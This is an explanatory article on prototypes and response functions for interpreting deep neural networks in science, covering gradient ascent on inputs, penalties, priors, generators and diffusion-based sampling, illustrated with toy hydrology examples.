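# Visualising deep networks with prototypes and response functions in scientific research

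## What prototypes and response functions are

Prototypes and response functions are two ways to visualise what a deep neural network has learned. A prototype is an input, such as a photograph, a stretch of DNA or a map of sea temperatures, that represents what makes a chosen part of the network respond strongly. A response function is a curve (or, with two inputs, a surface) that shows how the network's output, or a value inside it, changes as the user varies an input. Climate scientists, hydrologists, neuroscientists, geneticists and chemists have all used these methods, mostly on networks that already predict well.

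Scientists often want to know which properties of the data, or of the process that generated the data, led to a prediction, as well as to predict accurately. Raghu and Schmidt (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, identify this as a basic difference between scientific questions and the usual problems of machine learning. In a simple model, the coefficients provide some of this information. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher who predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, from their grades in Portuguese. Her linear model is 10.46 + 0.77*x*, where *x* is the Portuguese grade minus the average. The coefficient 0.77 means that the model predicts a mathematics grade 0.77 points higher for each extra point in Portuguese.

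She then fits a three-layer neural network to all the attributes in the dataset. The mean squared error on pupils outside the training set falls from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain presumably comes from the extra attributes rather than from the network. But she can now learn very little about pupils by reading the weights one by one, because a large weight may raise the prediction, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights. She can still choose inputs, run the network on them and look at the outputs.

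### The network as a function

A trained network is a function $f(x)$, where $x$ is a list of numbers such as pixel values or a week of rainfall readings. Each neuron in the network takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple transformation (Shen, 2017, *A trans-disciplinary review of deep learning research and its relevance for water resources scientists*). A common transformation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are close to the observations. After training, the weights are fixed and only $x$ varies.

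A *unit* is any single number that $f$ computes, whether intermediate or final. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on image networks in the online journal Distill, lists several quantities that a user might choose: the activation of one neuron at one position in the image, the activations of a whole channel (the same filter applied at every position), or a classifier's score for one class, before or after the network converts its scores into probabilities. With the weights fixed, the value of any unit is a function of the input, written $a(x)$, so we can ask the same questions about a neuron in the middle of the network as about the network's final prediction.

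The function $f$ returns an answer for every possible $x$, and most possible inputs look nothing like the training data. CaffeNet, an image classifier that researchers have often visualised, takes colour pictures 227 pixels wide and 227 high, so each picture is a list of 154,587 numbers. Nearly every list of that length would look like static. Training ties $f$ to evidence only for inputs close to real photographs. For other inputs, called *unrealistic inputs*, its values are whatever the fitted weights happen to produce. The size of the input space is also a reason to look beyond the training set. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that many informative images that would activate a unit may not exist in any collection.

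All of this is easier to see in a function with two inputs. Take a patch of ground, let $r$ be the rainfall and $s$ the wetness of the soil before the rain, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that a network has learned to predict the runoff as

$$q(r, s) = \max(0,\; r + s - 1).$$

The soil has room for $1 - s$ more water. Rain up to that amount soaks in, and the rest runs off. No hydrologist would use this for a real catchment, but it does reproduce a fact that Shen mentions, that the same rain gives different runoff on wet and on dry ground. It is also, literally, a very small network: one ReLU with a weight of 1 on each input and a constant of −1. Some of its values:

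| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| s = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| s = 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| s = 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

### Two questions about one function

Which input makes this unit respond most? In symbols, the user wants

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

the $x$ at which $a(x)$ is largest. Erhan, Bengio and others posed the problem in this form in 2009 and called it activation maximisation, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still states it in almost the same symbols. For the runoff function the answer is $r = 1$, $s = 1$: the heaviest rain on the wettest soil, with a runoff of 1. (For a real network nobody can read the answer off a table, and the usual method is to start from some input and climb the slope of $a$ in small steps.)

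This maximum exists only because the scale stops at 1. If $r$ could grow forever, so would $q$. The limits also matter in a wider class of networks. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, describe a theorem about layered networks in which every unit's output rises with its summed input, no layer is wider than the one before, and the weight matrices are non-degenerate. In such a network $a(x)$ cannot peak in the interior of the permitted inputs, so its maximum has to lie on their boundary. The choice of limits on $x$ therefore affects what the prototype looks like. DiMattina and Zhang also warn that even an interior maximum may be a ridge, along which a whole family of inputs does equally well. There can also be many equally good prototypes when the user asks for a specified value instead of the highest one. In the toy example, every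 point on the line from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5) gives a runoff of exactly 0.5, so any of them could serve as the prototype.

Users can also take a prototype from the data instead of searching input space for one. Nguyen and colleagues report that researchers commonly look at the nine images in a dataset that activate a unit most. These images are real, but they don't show which part of the image activated the unit. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, it might be responding to the bird or to the branch. Some networks are designed to learn a set of prototypes during training.

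A response function instead shows how the unit's value changes when one input changes. The user fixes $s$, moves $r$ from 0 to 1 and plots $q$. Each row of the table gives a few points on such a curve. At $s = 0.2$ the curve is flat until the rainfall reaches 0.8 and then rises with a slope of 1, whereas at $s = 0.8$ the rise begins at 0.2. Because the curve of runoff against rain depends on $s$, a plot of it is incomplete without a note of how the other inputs were set. The user can hold them at the values of a particular record, or set $r$ to the same value in every record and average the predictions, which gives the partial dependence.

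The most interesting feature of this function is its threshold at $r + s = 1$, which the prototype does not show. The product $r \times s$ has no threshold, but its maximum is also 1 and lies at the same corner. The prototypes alone therefore cannot distinguish the two functions, while a single response curve at $s = 0.5$ can. The drawback of response curves is that someone has to choose which input to vary. This is manageable with two inputs, or with twenty named ones, but not with 154,587 pixel values, because changing one pixel rarely has an effect worth plotting. That is probably the main reason prototypes are widely used for images and response curves for tables of named variables.

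Neurophysiologists asked both questions about living cells long before anyone asked them about networks. Nguyen and colleagues trace the prototype back to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat and found a cell in its visual cortex whose *preferred stimulus* was an edge at a certain angle. The counterpart of the response function is the *tuning curve*, which *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some parameter of the stimulus.

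Prototypes and response functions appear together in Shen's review, which sorts the methods for examining a trained deep network into three groups. The first traces a decision, or a feature inside the network, back to the parts of the input responsible for it. The second fits a simpler model that imitates the network and that people can read, such as a linear regression with few predictors. The third is visualisation, which Shen describes as "building prototypes or plotting response functions". Shen found no attempt by hydrologists to interpret their deep networks and thought that the prototype approach "seems quite alien to hydrology", but suggested that it might be used to produce a typical picture of a plant with a drought-related disease. The review's examples of unit responses come mainly from language models, where researchers plotted the activations of hidden units as the network processed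 a text. The term "response function" applies equally well to a plot of a network's output against one of its inputs, which readers are more likely to meet in the environmental sciences.

### The difference from an attribution map

Many of the pictures that scientists publish of their networks are attribution maps, also known as saliency maps or heatmaps, which are neither prototypes nor response functions. An attribution map scores how much each part of one given input contributed to one output. In an example from *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), a network has classified a photograph as "boat", and the heatmap colours the pixels that were relevant to that decision. *Feature Visualization* makes the same distinction between generating examples and studying which part of an example was responsible for the network's response.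 It adds that the terminology is unsettled, and that some papers have called attribution "feature visualization".

The toy function illustrates the difference. On a day with $r = 0.6$ and $s = 0.7$, the predicted runoff is 0.3. Sensitivity analysis, a simple attribution method, scores each input by the square of the local slope. Both slopes are 1, so rain and wetness each score 1. Another method multiplies each slope by the value of the input, which gives 0.6 for rain and 0.7 for wetness. These scores add up to 1.3 rather than the predicted 0.3 because of the constant −1 (Montavon and colleagues show that the scores for a ReLU network add up exactly to its output if it has no such constants). On a drier day, with $r = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$, the runoff and both slopes are 0, so the map is blank. Each map is correct for its own day, but neither shows the values of rain and wetness at which runoff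 begins.

Montavon and colleagues also show how the prototype question turns into the attribution question. Suppose the user wants a prototype that stays near a particular input $x_0$, say one patient's scan, and so penalises distance from it. As the penalty grows, the prototype moves closer to $x_0$, until it is a copy of the scan and the user learns nothing from it. It then makes more sense to ask which features of $x_0$ make it typical of its class. Prototypes also have another limitation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that feature visualisation helps to show what a network detects, but not how the network combines the detected pieces into a later decision.

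### Three things a claim can be about

Suppose someone looks at the toy network's response curves and says, "Runoff begins once rain and wetness together exceed 1." That sentence could be about any of three things, which Freiesleben and colleagues define. The *phenomenon* is the real-world process, here the ground and the water. The *data* are observations of that process. The *model* is the function that a learning algorithm has fitted to the data to predict new observations.

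As a claim about the network, the sentence is easy to check by running the network on more inputs. As a claim about the data, it means that runoff in the records tends to appear where $r + s$ passes 1, which can be checked against records, preferably ones not used in training. One claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose that the heaviest rain never fell on saturated soil during the years of measurement. Then the network's value at (1, 1), exactly where the toy function's prototype lies, is a fact only about the network, since another network could match every record equally well and give a different value there.

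Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish *model audit*, which examines the model for its own sake, from *scientific inference*, which uses the model to learn about the phenomenon, and they complain that current methods often conflate the two. An engineer who has to rely on the runoff network in the next storm has good reason to look at its output for (1, 1), whether or not that input was ever recorded, but the output is of little use to a hydrologist who wants to know how the ground behaves. The early work on prototypes shared the engineer's aim of understanding the network. Erhan and colleagues, in a passage that *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) quotes, hoped that such pictures would "help understand the nature of the functions learned by the network".

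A claim about the natural process needs more than either, and two outside requirements come up repeatedly. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, treat knowledge of the field as a prerequisite for any scientific outcome, because an interpretation of the model is not an explanation by itself. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, add that neither accurate prediction nor an accurate picture of the model shows whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Suppose the soil in the runoff records is wet mostly in winter, when the trees are bare and take up little water. The network has no input for trees, so its response to wetness will include some of their effect. The resulting curve would describe the network correctly and match the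 records, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict what happens when a farmer soaks the same ground in July.

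## Building a prototype by gradient ascent on the input

The usual way to find a prototype reuses the method that trained the network. During training, the computer calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts the weights. To build a prototype, it calculates how a small change in each input value would change the chosen unit's activation, then adjusts the input instead.

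### The algorithm

Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, set out the procedure for climate scientists under the name "backwards optimization". With a few options added from other fields, it runs as follows:

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a unit to maximise, or a value for it to reach.
3. Create a starting input of the same shape as the training records. It can be all zeros, random noise or a real record.
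4. Run the network on this input and compute the gradient of the unit with respect to the input.
5. Move the input a small step in the direction of the gradient.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the unit stops rising, passes a threshold or has had a fixed number of updates.

Most users also subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for inputs they consider implausible, so that the objective and the update rule become

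$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big], \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} - \lambda \frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\right),$$

with both derivatives taken at $x_t$. The step size $\varepsilon$ and the penalty weight $\lambda$ are the user's choice. For CaffeNet the gradient has 154,587 entries. Estimating them by changing one number at a time would take about as many runs of the network. Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in training, gets all of them from one pass forward through the layers and one pass back.

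A linear unit, $a(x) = w \cdot x$, shows what the penalty contributes. Without one there is no maximum, because doubling an input that points along $w$ doubles the response. If $R(x)$ is $\|x\|^2$, the sum of the squared inputs, the gradient of the objective is $w - 2\lambda x$, which is zero at

$$x^* = \frac{w}{2\lambda}.$$

With $w = (2, -1)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the prototype is $(2, -1)$, the same as the weights. A search from zero with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ moves first to (0.2, −0.1), reaches about (1.30, −0.65) after ten steps and then approaches (2, −1) more and more slowly. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the prototype would be (20, −10). Changing $\lambda$ therefore changes the size of the prototype but not its proportions, which come from the network. If the inputs were temperature changes in two places, the 2 to 1 ratio of warming in one to cooling in the other would come from the network,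 but the values of 2 degrees and 1 degree would depend on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

The runoff function, $q(r, s) = \max(0, r + s - 1)$, is harder to climb. Suppose we clip both inputs to the range from 0 to 1, use a step of 0.1 and leave out the penalty. Wherever $r + s$ exceeds 1 the gradient is (1, 1), so a search from (0.6, 0.6) reaches (1, 1) in four steps. A search from any point with $r + s$ below 1, such as (0, 0), never moves because the gradient there is zero. These points make up half of the permitted square, so a user who picked starting points at random would fail about half the time. Only a failed search gives any hint of the threshold at $r + s = 1$, and most people would just start again from another point.

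Maximising the sum inside the ReLU instead of its output avoids this stall. The sum $r + s - 1$ has a slope of 1 in both inputs everywhere, so even the search from (0, 0) reaches (1, 1), in ten steps. In a deep network, the ReLUs in earlier layers can still block parts of the gradient, but they seldom block all of it.

### From digits to photographs

The first published searches of this kind already used the sum before the final transformation. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) studied networks trained without labels, some on handwritten digits and some on small patches of natural photographs. They kept the size of the input fixed, instead of using a penalty, by rescaling it after every step to the average norm of the training examples. For a unit in the first layer, this gives a prototype proportional to the weights, as in the linear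 example. Deeper units had no such simple solution, so for each one they ran the search from nine different images of random noise and kept the result with the highest activation.

Most of the nine starting points led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised Erhan and colleagues, since a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the image and could easily have many peaks. Some of the third-layer prototypes from the digit networks looked like distorted digits, while some from the photograph patches showed corners. When they presented each unit's prototype to the other units, they found that most prototypes were fairly specific to their own unit. But when they moved from patches of 12 × 12 pixels to patches of 20 × 20, the searches no longer converged on a single maximum. They suspected that the method had worked on the smaller patches and the digits because those data were simple.

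Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved to full photographs. They trained a classifier on 1.2 million images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and built prototypes for the output units of several classes. Each output unit has a name, such as "goose", so a viewer can at least judge whether the picture fits it. They maximised the class score minus $\lambda\|x\|^2$. Because they had subtracted the average training image from all their data, starting from zeros meant starting from the average photograph, and they added the average back at the end. The results were recognisable but odd. Montavon and colleagues describe the typical product of this penalty as a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) obtained clearer pictures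 by combining several penalties and similar constraints, and much of the later work on photographs has taken the same approach.

### Raw score, probability or a set value

A classifier computes a raw score $a_c$ for each class $c$ and then usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

The user can maximise either the raw score for a class or its probability, but the two can rank images differently. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, bee and wasp. A picture that scores 1 for bee and −9 for wasp has a bee probability of 0.99995, while one that scores 10 for bee and 9 for wasp has a bee probability of 0.73. Maximising the probability favours the first picture, even though the second excites the bee unit far more, because lowering the wasp score raises the probability just as much as raising the bee score. Simonyan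 and colleagues chose the raw score for this reason. They also tried the probability and found the resulting images less distinct. The 2025 experiments in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* also use raw scores, for the same reason.

Raw scores have a weakness of their own. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image built to excite the unit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike, and "impala" may even come out ahead. Such a prototype doesn't show what is special about hartebeest. They prefer the logarithm of the probability, and the gradients explain why:

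$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\,\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x}.$$

The gradients of the probability and the log-probability point the same way, but the probability's gradient is multiplied by $p_c$. If a search starts where a thousand classes are equally likely, $p_c$ is 0.001, so the steps are a thousand times smaller than with the log-probability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that poor scaling of this kind, rather than the presence of the other classes, may be why earlier attempts with probabilities worked badly. It seems sensible to use the raw score to find out what excites a unit, and the log-probability to find what separates one class from the rest.

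When the output is a physical quantity, the user can set a target $t$ and minimise $(a(x) - t)^2$, which is often more useful than finding a maximum. For example, someone studying what produces an ordinary flood may have no use for the wettest input that a runoff model can accept. For the toy function with $t = 0.5$, a search from (0.6, 0.6) ends at (0.75, 0.75), and one from (0.8, 0.4) ends at (0.95, 0.55). Both endpoints lie on the line of equally good prototypes, and which one the search reaches depends only on where it starts.

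Toms and colleagues also work towards a target, which is full confidence in one of two classes. They measure the distance from it with the loss used to train the network, which here equals $-\log p_c$. In their example, the loss falls from 2.30, when the network gives the class a probability of 0.1, to 1.61 at a probability of 0.2, and then on towards 0. Gradient descent on this loss is the same as gradient ascent on the log-probability. Softmax can approach a probability of 1 but never reach it, so they stop when further steps no longer reduce the loss.

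### What penalties and random transformations remove

Without added constraints, gradient ascent on the input of a photograph classifier tends to produce speckle. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like coloured noise to a person. Simple remedies address different parts of this problem.

The size penalty $\|x\|^2$ removes extreme pixel values but does little about speckle, because it ignores where the values are. For example, the pixel rows 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 both have a squared size of 3. Total variation, the most common smoothness penalty, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which come to 5 for the first row and 1 for the second. Some users get a similar effect by blurring the image slightly at every step.

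With random transformations, the computer applies a small random shift, rotation or rescaling $\tau$ to the image before each step and computes the gradient for the altered version. Over many steps this maximises the average of $a(\tau(x))$ instead of $a(x)$, so a pattern survives only if the unit still responds after the image has moved. Black and white stripes one pixel wide disappear because a one-pixel shift puts every black stripe where a white one was, and gradient contributions that depended on exact alignment cancel. A broad patch of colour hardly changes under the same shift.

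Current implementations for photographs often combine all of these. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) builds prototypes for features that a small extra network extracts from the activations of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. The search starts from noise and subtracts a size penalty and a total variation penalty from the objective. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it at random by up to 8 pixels, rescales and rotates it, and crops it back to 224 × 224 before passing it to the network. For a feature associated with golf balls, vague circles appear first, followed by the dimpled texture.

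Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, target a direction $v$ in the space of a layer's activations and maximise the similarity between that direction and the activations $f(x)$:

$$\frac{f(x) \cdot v}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

They too report fine-grained artefacts when optimising the similarity alone, and they use an off-the-shelf program with its default rotations, rescaling and cropping.

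*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* adds a change of coordinates. The search adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequency, and an inverse Fourier transform turns them into a picture, for 1,000 steps with random transformations at each. According to the article, working with frequencies suppresses fine noise by itself. That is doubtful for the algorithm as printed, which takes plain gradient steps: apart from a constant factor, a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, and the direction of steepest ascent stays the same. To favour coarse patterns, the user would also have to give low frequencies larger steps than high ones. The random transformations may well be doing most of the work. (Other implementations replace these hand-made constraints with a model that has learned what real inputs look like.)

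### Maps are not photographs

These defaults suit photographs, in which a dog is still a dog if it moves to the left, but position matters on a map of the ocean. Toms and colleagues use networks that read a map as a long list of values, with separate weights for each grid cell and therefore for each place on Earth. On a map with cells two degrees wide, Flovik's shift of 8 pixels would move a patch of warm water by 16 degrees, or nearly 1,800 kilometres at the equator, which might put it off another coast or on land. A search with random shifts would blur or erase the feature that a climate scientist wants to locate. Rotation turns a contrast between north and south partly into one between east and west. If the inputs include winds, it also leaves the eastward and northward components pointing the wrong way. Small shifts may be harmless when the network receives patches cut out around individual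 storms, since the exact centre of such a patch is somewhat arbitrary.

Penalties need the same scrutiny. A size penalty, which shrinks the inputs towards zero, makes sense if zero means average conditions, but zero kelvins is absolute zero. If a record includes pressures near 100,000 pascals and temperatures near 300 kelvins, the penalty also falls almost entirely on the pressures. Subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation fixes both problems, and the user can convert the finished prototype back into physical units. The smoothness penalty is reasonable for the open ocean but wrong at a weather front or a coastline, or for rain that falls on only one side of a mountain range.

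Physical limits matter more for scientific inputs than for pictures. Erhan and colleagues got worse results when they forced pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, and they argued that a picture of what a unit detects need not be a valid image. A hydrologist has more reason to enforce limits, because rainfall can't be negative.

### Different starts and blended causes

Gradient ascent only ever climbs the slope it is on, so the starting point can decide the answer. Suppose that a second toy network predicts floods from rain $r$ and snowmelt $m$, again on a scale from 0 to 1:

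$$u(r, m) = \max(0,\; r - 0.5) + \max(0,\; m - 0.5).$$

Suppose also that the records contain autumn floods from rain and spring floods from snowmelt, but no day with a lot of both. With the same step of 0.1 and the same clipping as before, the search gives:

| Start (r, m) | End (r, m) | Predicted flood |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | (1, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 1) | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (1, 1) | 1.0 |
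| (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 |

The first two runs each recover one real cause of floods. The third combines them into a day that never occurred, and it reaches the highest value. A user who restarts several times and keeps the best result, as Erhan and colleagues did, will keep the combination and discard the two real causes. The final result, (1, 1), does not show whether the network needs both rain and snowmelt, as the runoff function needs both rain and wet soil, or whether either would be enough.

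Real prototypes show the same thing. Simonyan and colleagues point out that a single one of their images captures several aspects of a class. In some of the images that Nguyen and colleagues review, pieces of bell pepper are scattered over the whole picture, because adding another piece of shiny green skin easily raises the score. Toms and colleagues warn that when different patterns of climate variability can lead to the same outcome, the optimal input may combine them instead of showing how each one behaves separately.

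Agreement between restarts is weak evidence that a unit responds to only one kind of input. Toms and colleagues found that starting from zeros instead of noise made no difference in their examples, and Nguyen and colleagues report that different noise images often lead to similar results even for units known to respond to several kinds of picture. This is probably because random noise over thousands of pixels contains a little of each pattern, much like the start at (0.6, 0.6), where both slopes are already active.

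More varied starting points help. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that sorts the training images into clusters and starts one search from the average image of each cluster. Another method rewards the search for moving away from a reference image, but the researcher must then decide how different two prototypes should be. Toms and colleagues mention starting from a real record, which in the flood example would mean running one search from an autumn flood and another from a spring flood. The risk is that the search may barely change the record it starts from. For example, a search that starts from a photograph of a school bus can produce an image that looks almost the same to a person but that the network labels "ostrich".

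A blend can also come from the unit itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a layer's activations for 50 pictures with cars and 50 without, which gave them a direction for "car". When they maximised similarity to that direction, the prototype also showed vegetation and stretches of road. Restarts would not have removed them, since cars in photographs usually stand on roads and the classifier had learned to detect the roads as well. The researchers then trained a second classifier on pictures without cars that the first had mistaken for cars. When they subtracted the part of the first direction that it shared with the second, the roads and plants became much fainter.

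## Keeping prototypes realistic with priors and generators

Penalties on size and roughness are crude statements about which inputs occur in reality. A more exact statement is a probability model $p(x)$, fitted to real data, that gives high values to inputs like those in the records and low values to static. Montavon and colleagues call such a model an "expert", though the usual name is a *prior*. To find a prototype for class $c$, the search then maximises

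$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x),$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the network's probability for the class. Bayes' rule explains why this sum makes sense:

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(c)}.$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the objective minus $\log p(c)$, which does not depend on $x$. The input that maximises the objective is therefore the most probable input for the class, provided the network's probabilities and the data model are both correct.

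Take the floods from rain and snowmelt again, and suppose that there are only four types of day:

| Type of day | Share of all days | Network's flood probability | Product | Share of floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain only | 4% | 50% | 2.00% | 55.5% |
| Heavy snowmelt only | 3% | 50% | 1.50% | 41.6% |
| Both | 0.01% | 99% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Neither | 92.99% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 2.6% |

On its own, the network's probability is highest for a day with both, the combination that gradient ascent found earlier. Multiplying it by the share of days moves the maximum to heavy rain.

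The older penalties fit the same scheme. Apart from a constant, $-\lambda\|x\|^2$ is the logarithm of a Gaussian density centred on zero, so using this penalty means assuming that pixels vary independently around their averages. Without a penalty, all images are treated as equally likely.

The most probable input can be far from typical, however. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a record contains 100 independent numbers, each with a standard bell-shaped distribution. The most probable record is all zeros, yet fewer than one record in a million is within half a typical record's distance from it. If the numbers were temperature anomalies at 100 weather stations, the most probable day would have exactly average temperatures at every station, but such a day would never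 occur in practice.

### How strong the prior should be

Montavon and colleagues describe four cases, ranging from an absent or very coarse prior to an overfitted one. Without a prior, the search maximises $p(c \mid x)$ alone and may end far from any data. An overfitted prior favours its training data so heavily that the search in effect maximises $p(x)$, and the network has little effect on the result.

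Putting a weight on $\log p(x)$ has a similar effect in the flood example. With a weight below about 0.11, the maximum is the day with both causes. Between 0.11 and about 1.98, it is the day with heavy rain alone. Above that, the "prototype of a flood" is a day with neither rain nor snowmelt, because such days are common.

How strong the prior should be depends on its purpose. Someone checking the network may want to see the day with both causes, because the network could be badly wrong about it and a strong prior would hide the fault. Montavon and colleagues therefore warn against overfitted priors for this use and suggest that a slightly underfitted one, such as a preference for natural colours, can be enough. For someone who already trusts the network and wants to know what a flood looks like, a weak prior is the bigger problem, since the prototype may not resemble any real flood.

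### Searching over codes

For photographs, a good $p(x)$ is hard to fit and hard to maximise. A generator offers a way round this. It takes a short list of random numbers, the *code* $z$, and a decoding function $g$ turns the code into an input. In a generative adversarial network, one common type, the decoder trains in competition with a second network that tries to tell its products from real data. The search for a prototype then becomes

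$$\max_z \; \log p(c \mid g(z)) - \lambda\|z\|^2.$$

The search backpropagates the gradient through the classifier and then the generator, and updates only the code. The prototype is $g(z^*)$, the generator's output for the optimised code $z^*$. Each change to the code alters many pixels together, so the search is less likely to produce speckle.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied this to CaffeNet in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Their generator reconstructs photographs from the 4,096 activations of one of CaffeNet's later layers, so the search covers 4,096 numbers instead of 154,587 pixel values. They also clipped each activation to a range based on its values for real photographs. Many of the resulting pictures show one whole object in natural colours. Using activations from earlier layers worked less well and gave repeated fragments,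 perhaps because each of those activations controls only a small area. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings by looking at the pictures, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the unit.

The penalty on $z$ favours probable codes, but Montavon and colleagues caution that a probable code need not give a probable input. For example, a generator might take a single number as its code and produce rain floods for negative codes and snowmelt floods for positive ones. Zero would be the most probable code, but it would produce a flood halfway between the two, which may never occur.

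Montavon and colleagues compared three priors on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a three-layer classifier. The first was a penalty on the distance from the digit's average image, the second was a density model called a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, and the third was a generator with a penalty on the distance from the digit's average code. The classifier assigned every prototype to its digit with full certainty, but only the density model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits. Because the classifier was the same each time, the extra sharpness must have come largely from the priors.

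### Several prototypes for one unit

No single prototype can represent the floods in the table, since heavy rain accounts for 55.5% of them and snowmelt for 41.6%. Besides varying the starting point, a user can add random noise $\eta_t$ at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(c \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \eta_t.$$

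The first gradient leads towards the class and the second towards realistic inputs, while the noise keeps the search moving. With suitable settings, the search approximately samples from $p(x \mid c)$ instead of looking for its peak. A long enough run would visit both kinds of flood. The search moves very slowly between dissimilar kinds of image in pixel space, so users usually run it over codes instead. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that noise and a learned prior on the codes gave more varied images than the 2016 method, whose results tend to resemble the nine real images that activate the unit most.

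Generating an image that activates two units together can also reveal different kinds of images that one of them responds to. "Castle" plus "candle" produces a castle on fire, while "piano" plus "candle" produces a candle on a piano, and both images strongly activate the candle unit. The unit that is easier to activate tends to dominate the image, so the 2016 experiments added a penalty on the difference between the two activations.

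Variety within a class can also make its prototypes worse. The 2016 method often produced patches of fur for a dog class instead of a whole dog. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with similar problems, moved the pictures showing the object in a standard view into new classes, and trained a network on the old and new classes together. The new school bus unit produced whole buses, while the old one still produced partial views. Only 2% of the original school bus pictures showed the standard view, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird whose prototypes came out well. The partial views seem to reflect the training pictures rather than a failure of the search.

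### Sampling with a diffusion model

Zhou and colleagues abandon the single best image altogether. They look for a distribution of images $q(x)$ that stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, $p(x)$, while the unit's average value reaches a chosen level. If closeness means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, the solution is

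$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives stronger responses. This is the Bayesian objective with $\beta a(x)$ in place of $\log p(c \mid x)$, so it also works for hidden units, which have no class probability.

The images are generated with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's value at that estimate, and uses the gradient to adjust the image. The adjustment is approximate because exact sampling needs a correction that is generally impossible to compute.

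They tested the method on DINOv3, a vision model from 2025. The units were features from a variant of the *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of 100 random features, four people and two AI models scored sets of four images from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The raters didn't know which method had made the images. All six gave the new method the highest average. The four people's averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57 for the new method, from 1.02 to 2.77 for MACO, which optimises the image directly, and from 1.31 to 2.24 for DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt whose generated images activate the unit.

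The average activations were similar for all three methods, between 15.3 and 16.5, so the new method produced clearer images without much weaker activations. But the raters judged whether they could see a concept, which doesn't show that the feature detects it. They also had no sets of real images to score for comparison.

Searching over prompts is limited because a prompt can specify only what words can describe. *DEXTER* (2025) also searches for a prompt, one made of ordinary words. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on one feature, it reached only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

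One feature seems to be about tennis. At low activations, the samples show green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a ball. Samples at high activations always include a ball, but the surroundings vary more. A prototype at the maximum would have shown the ball but not the court. This is only one example, but it suggests producing prototypes at several activation levels instead of only the highest.

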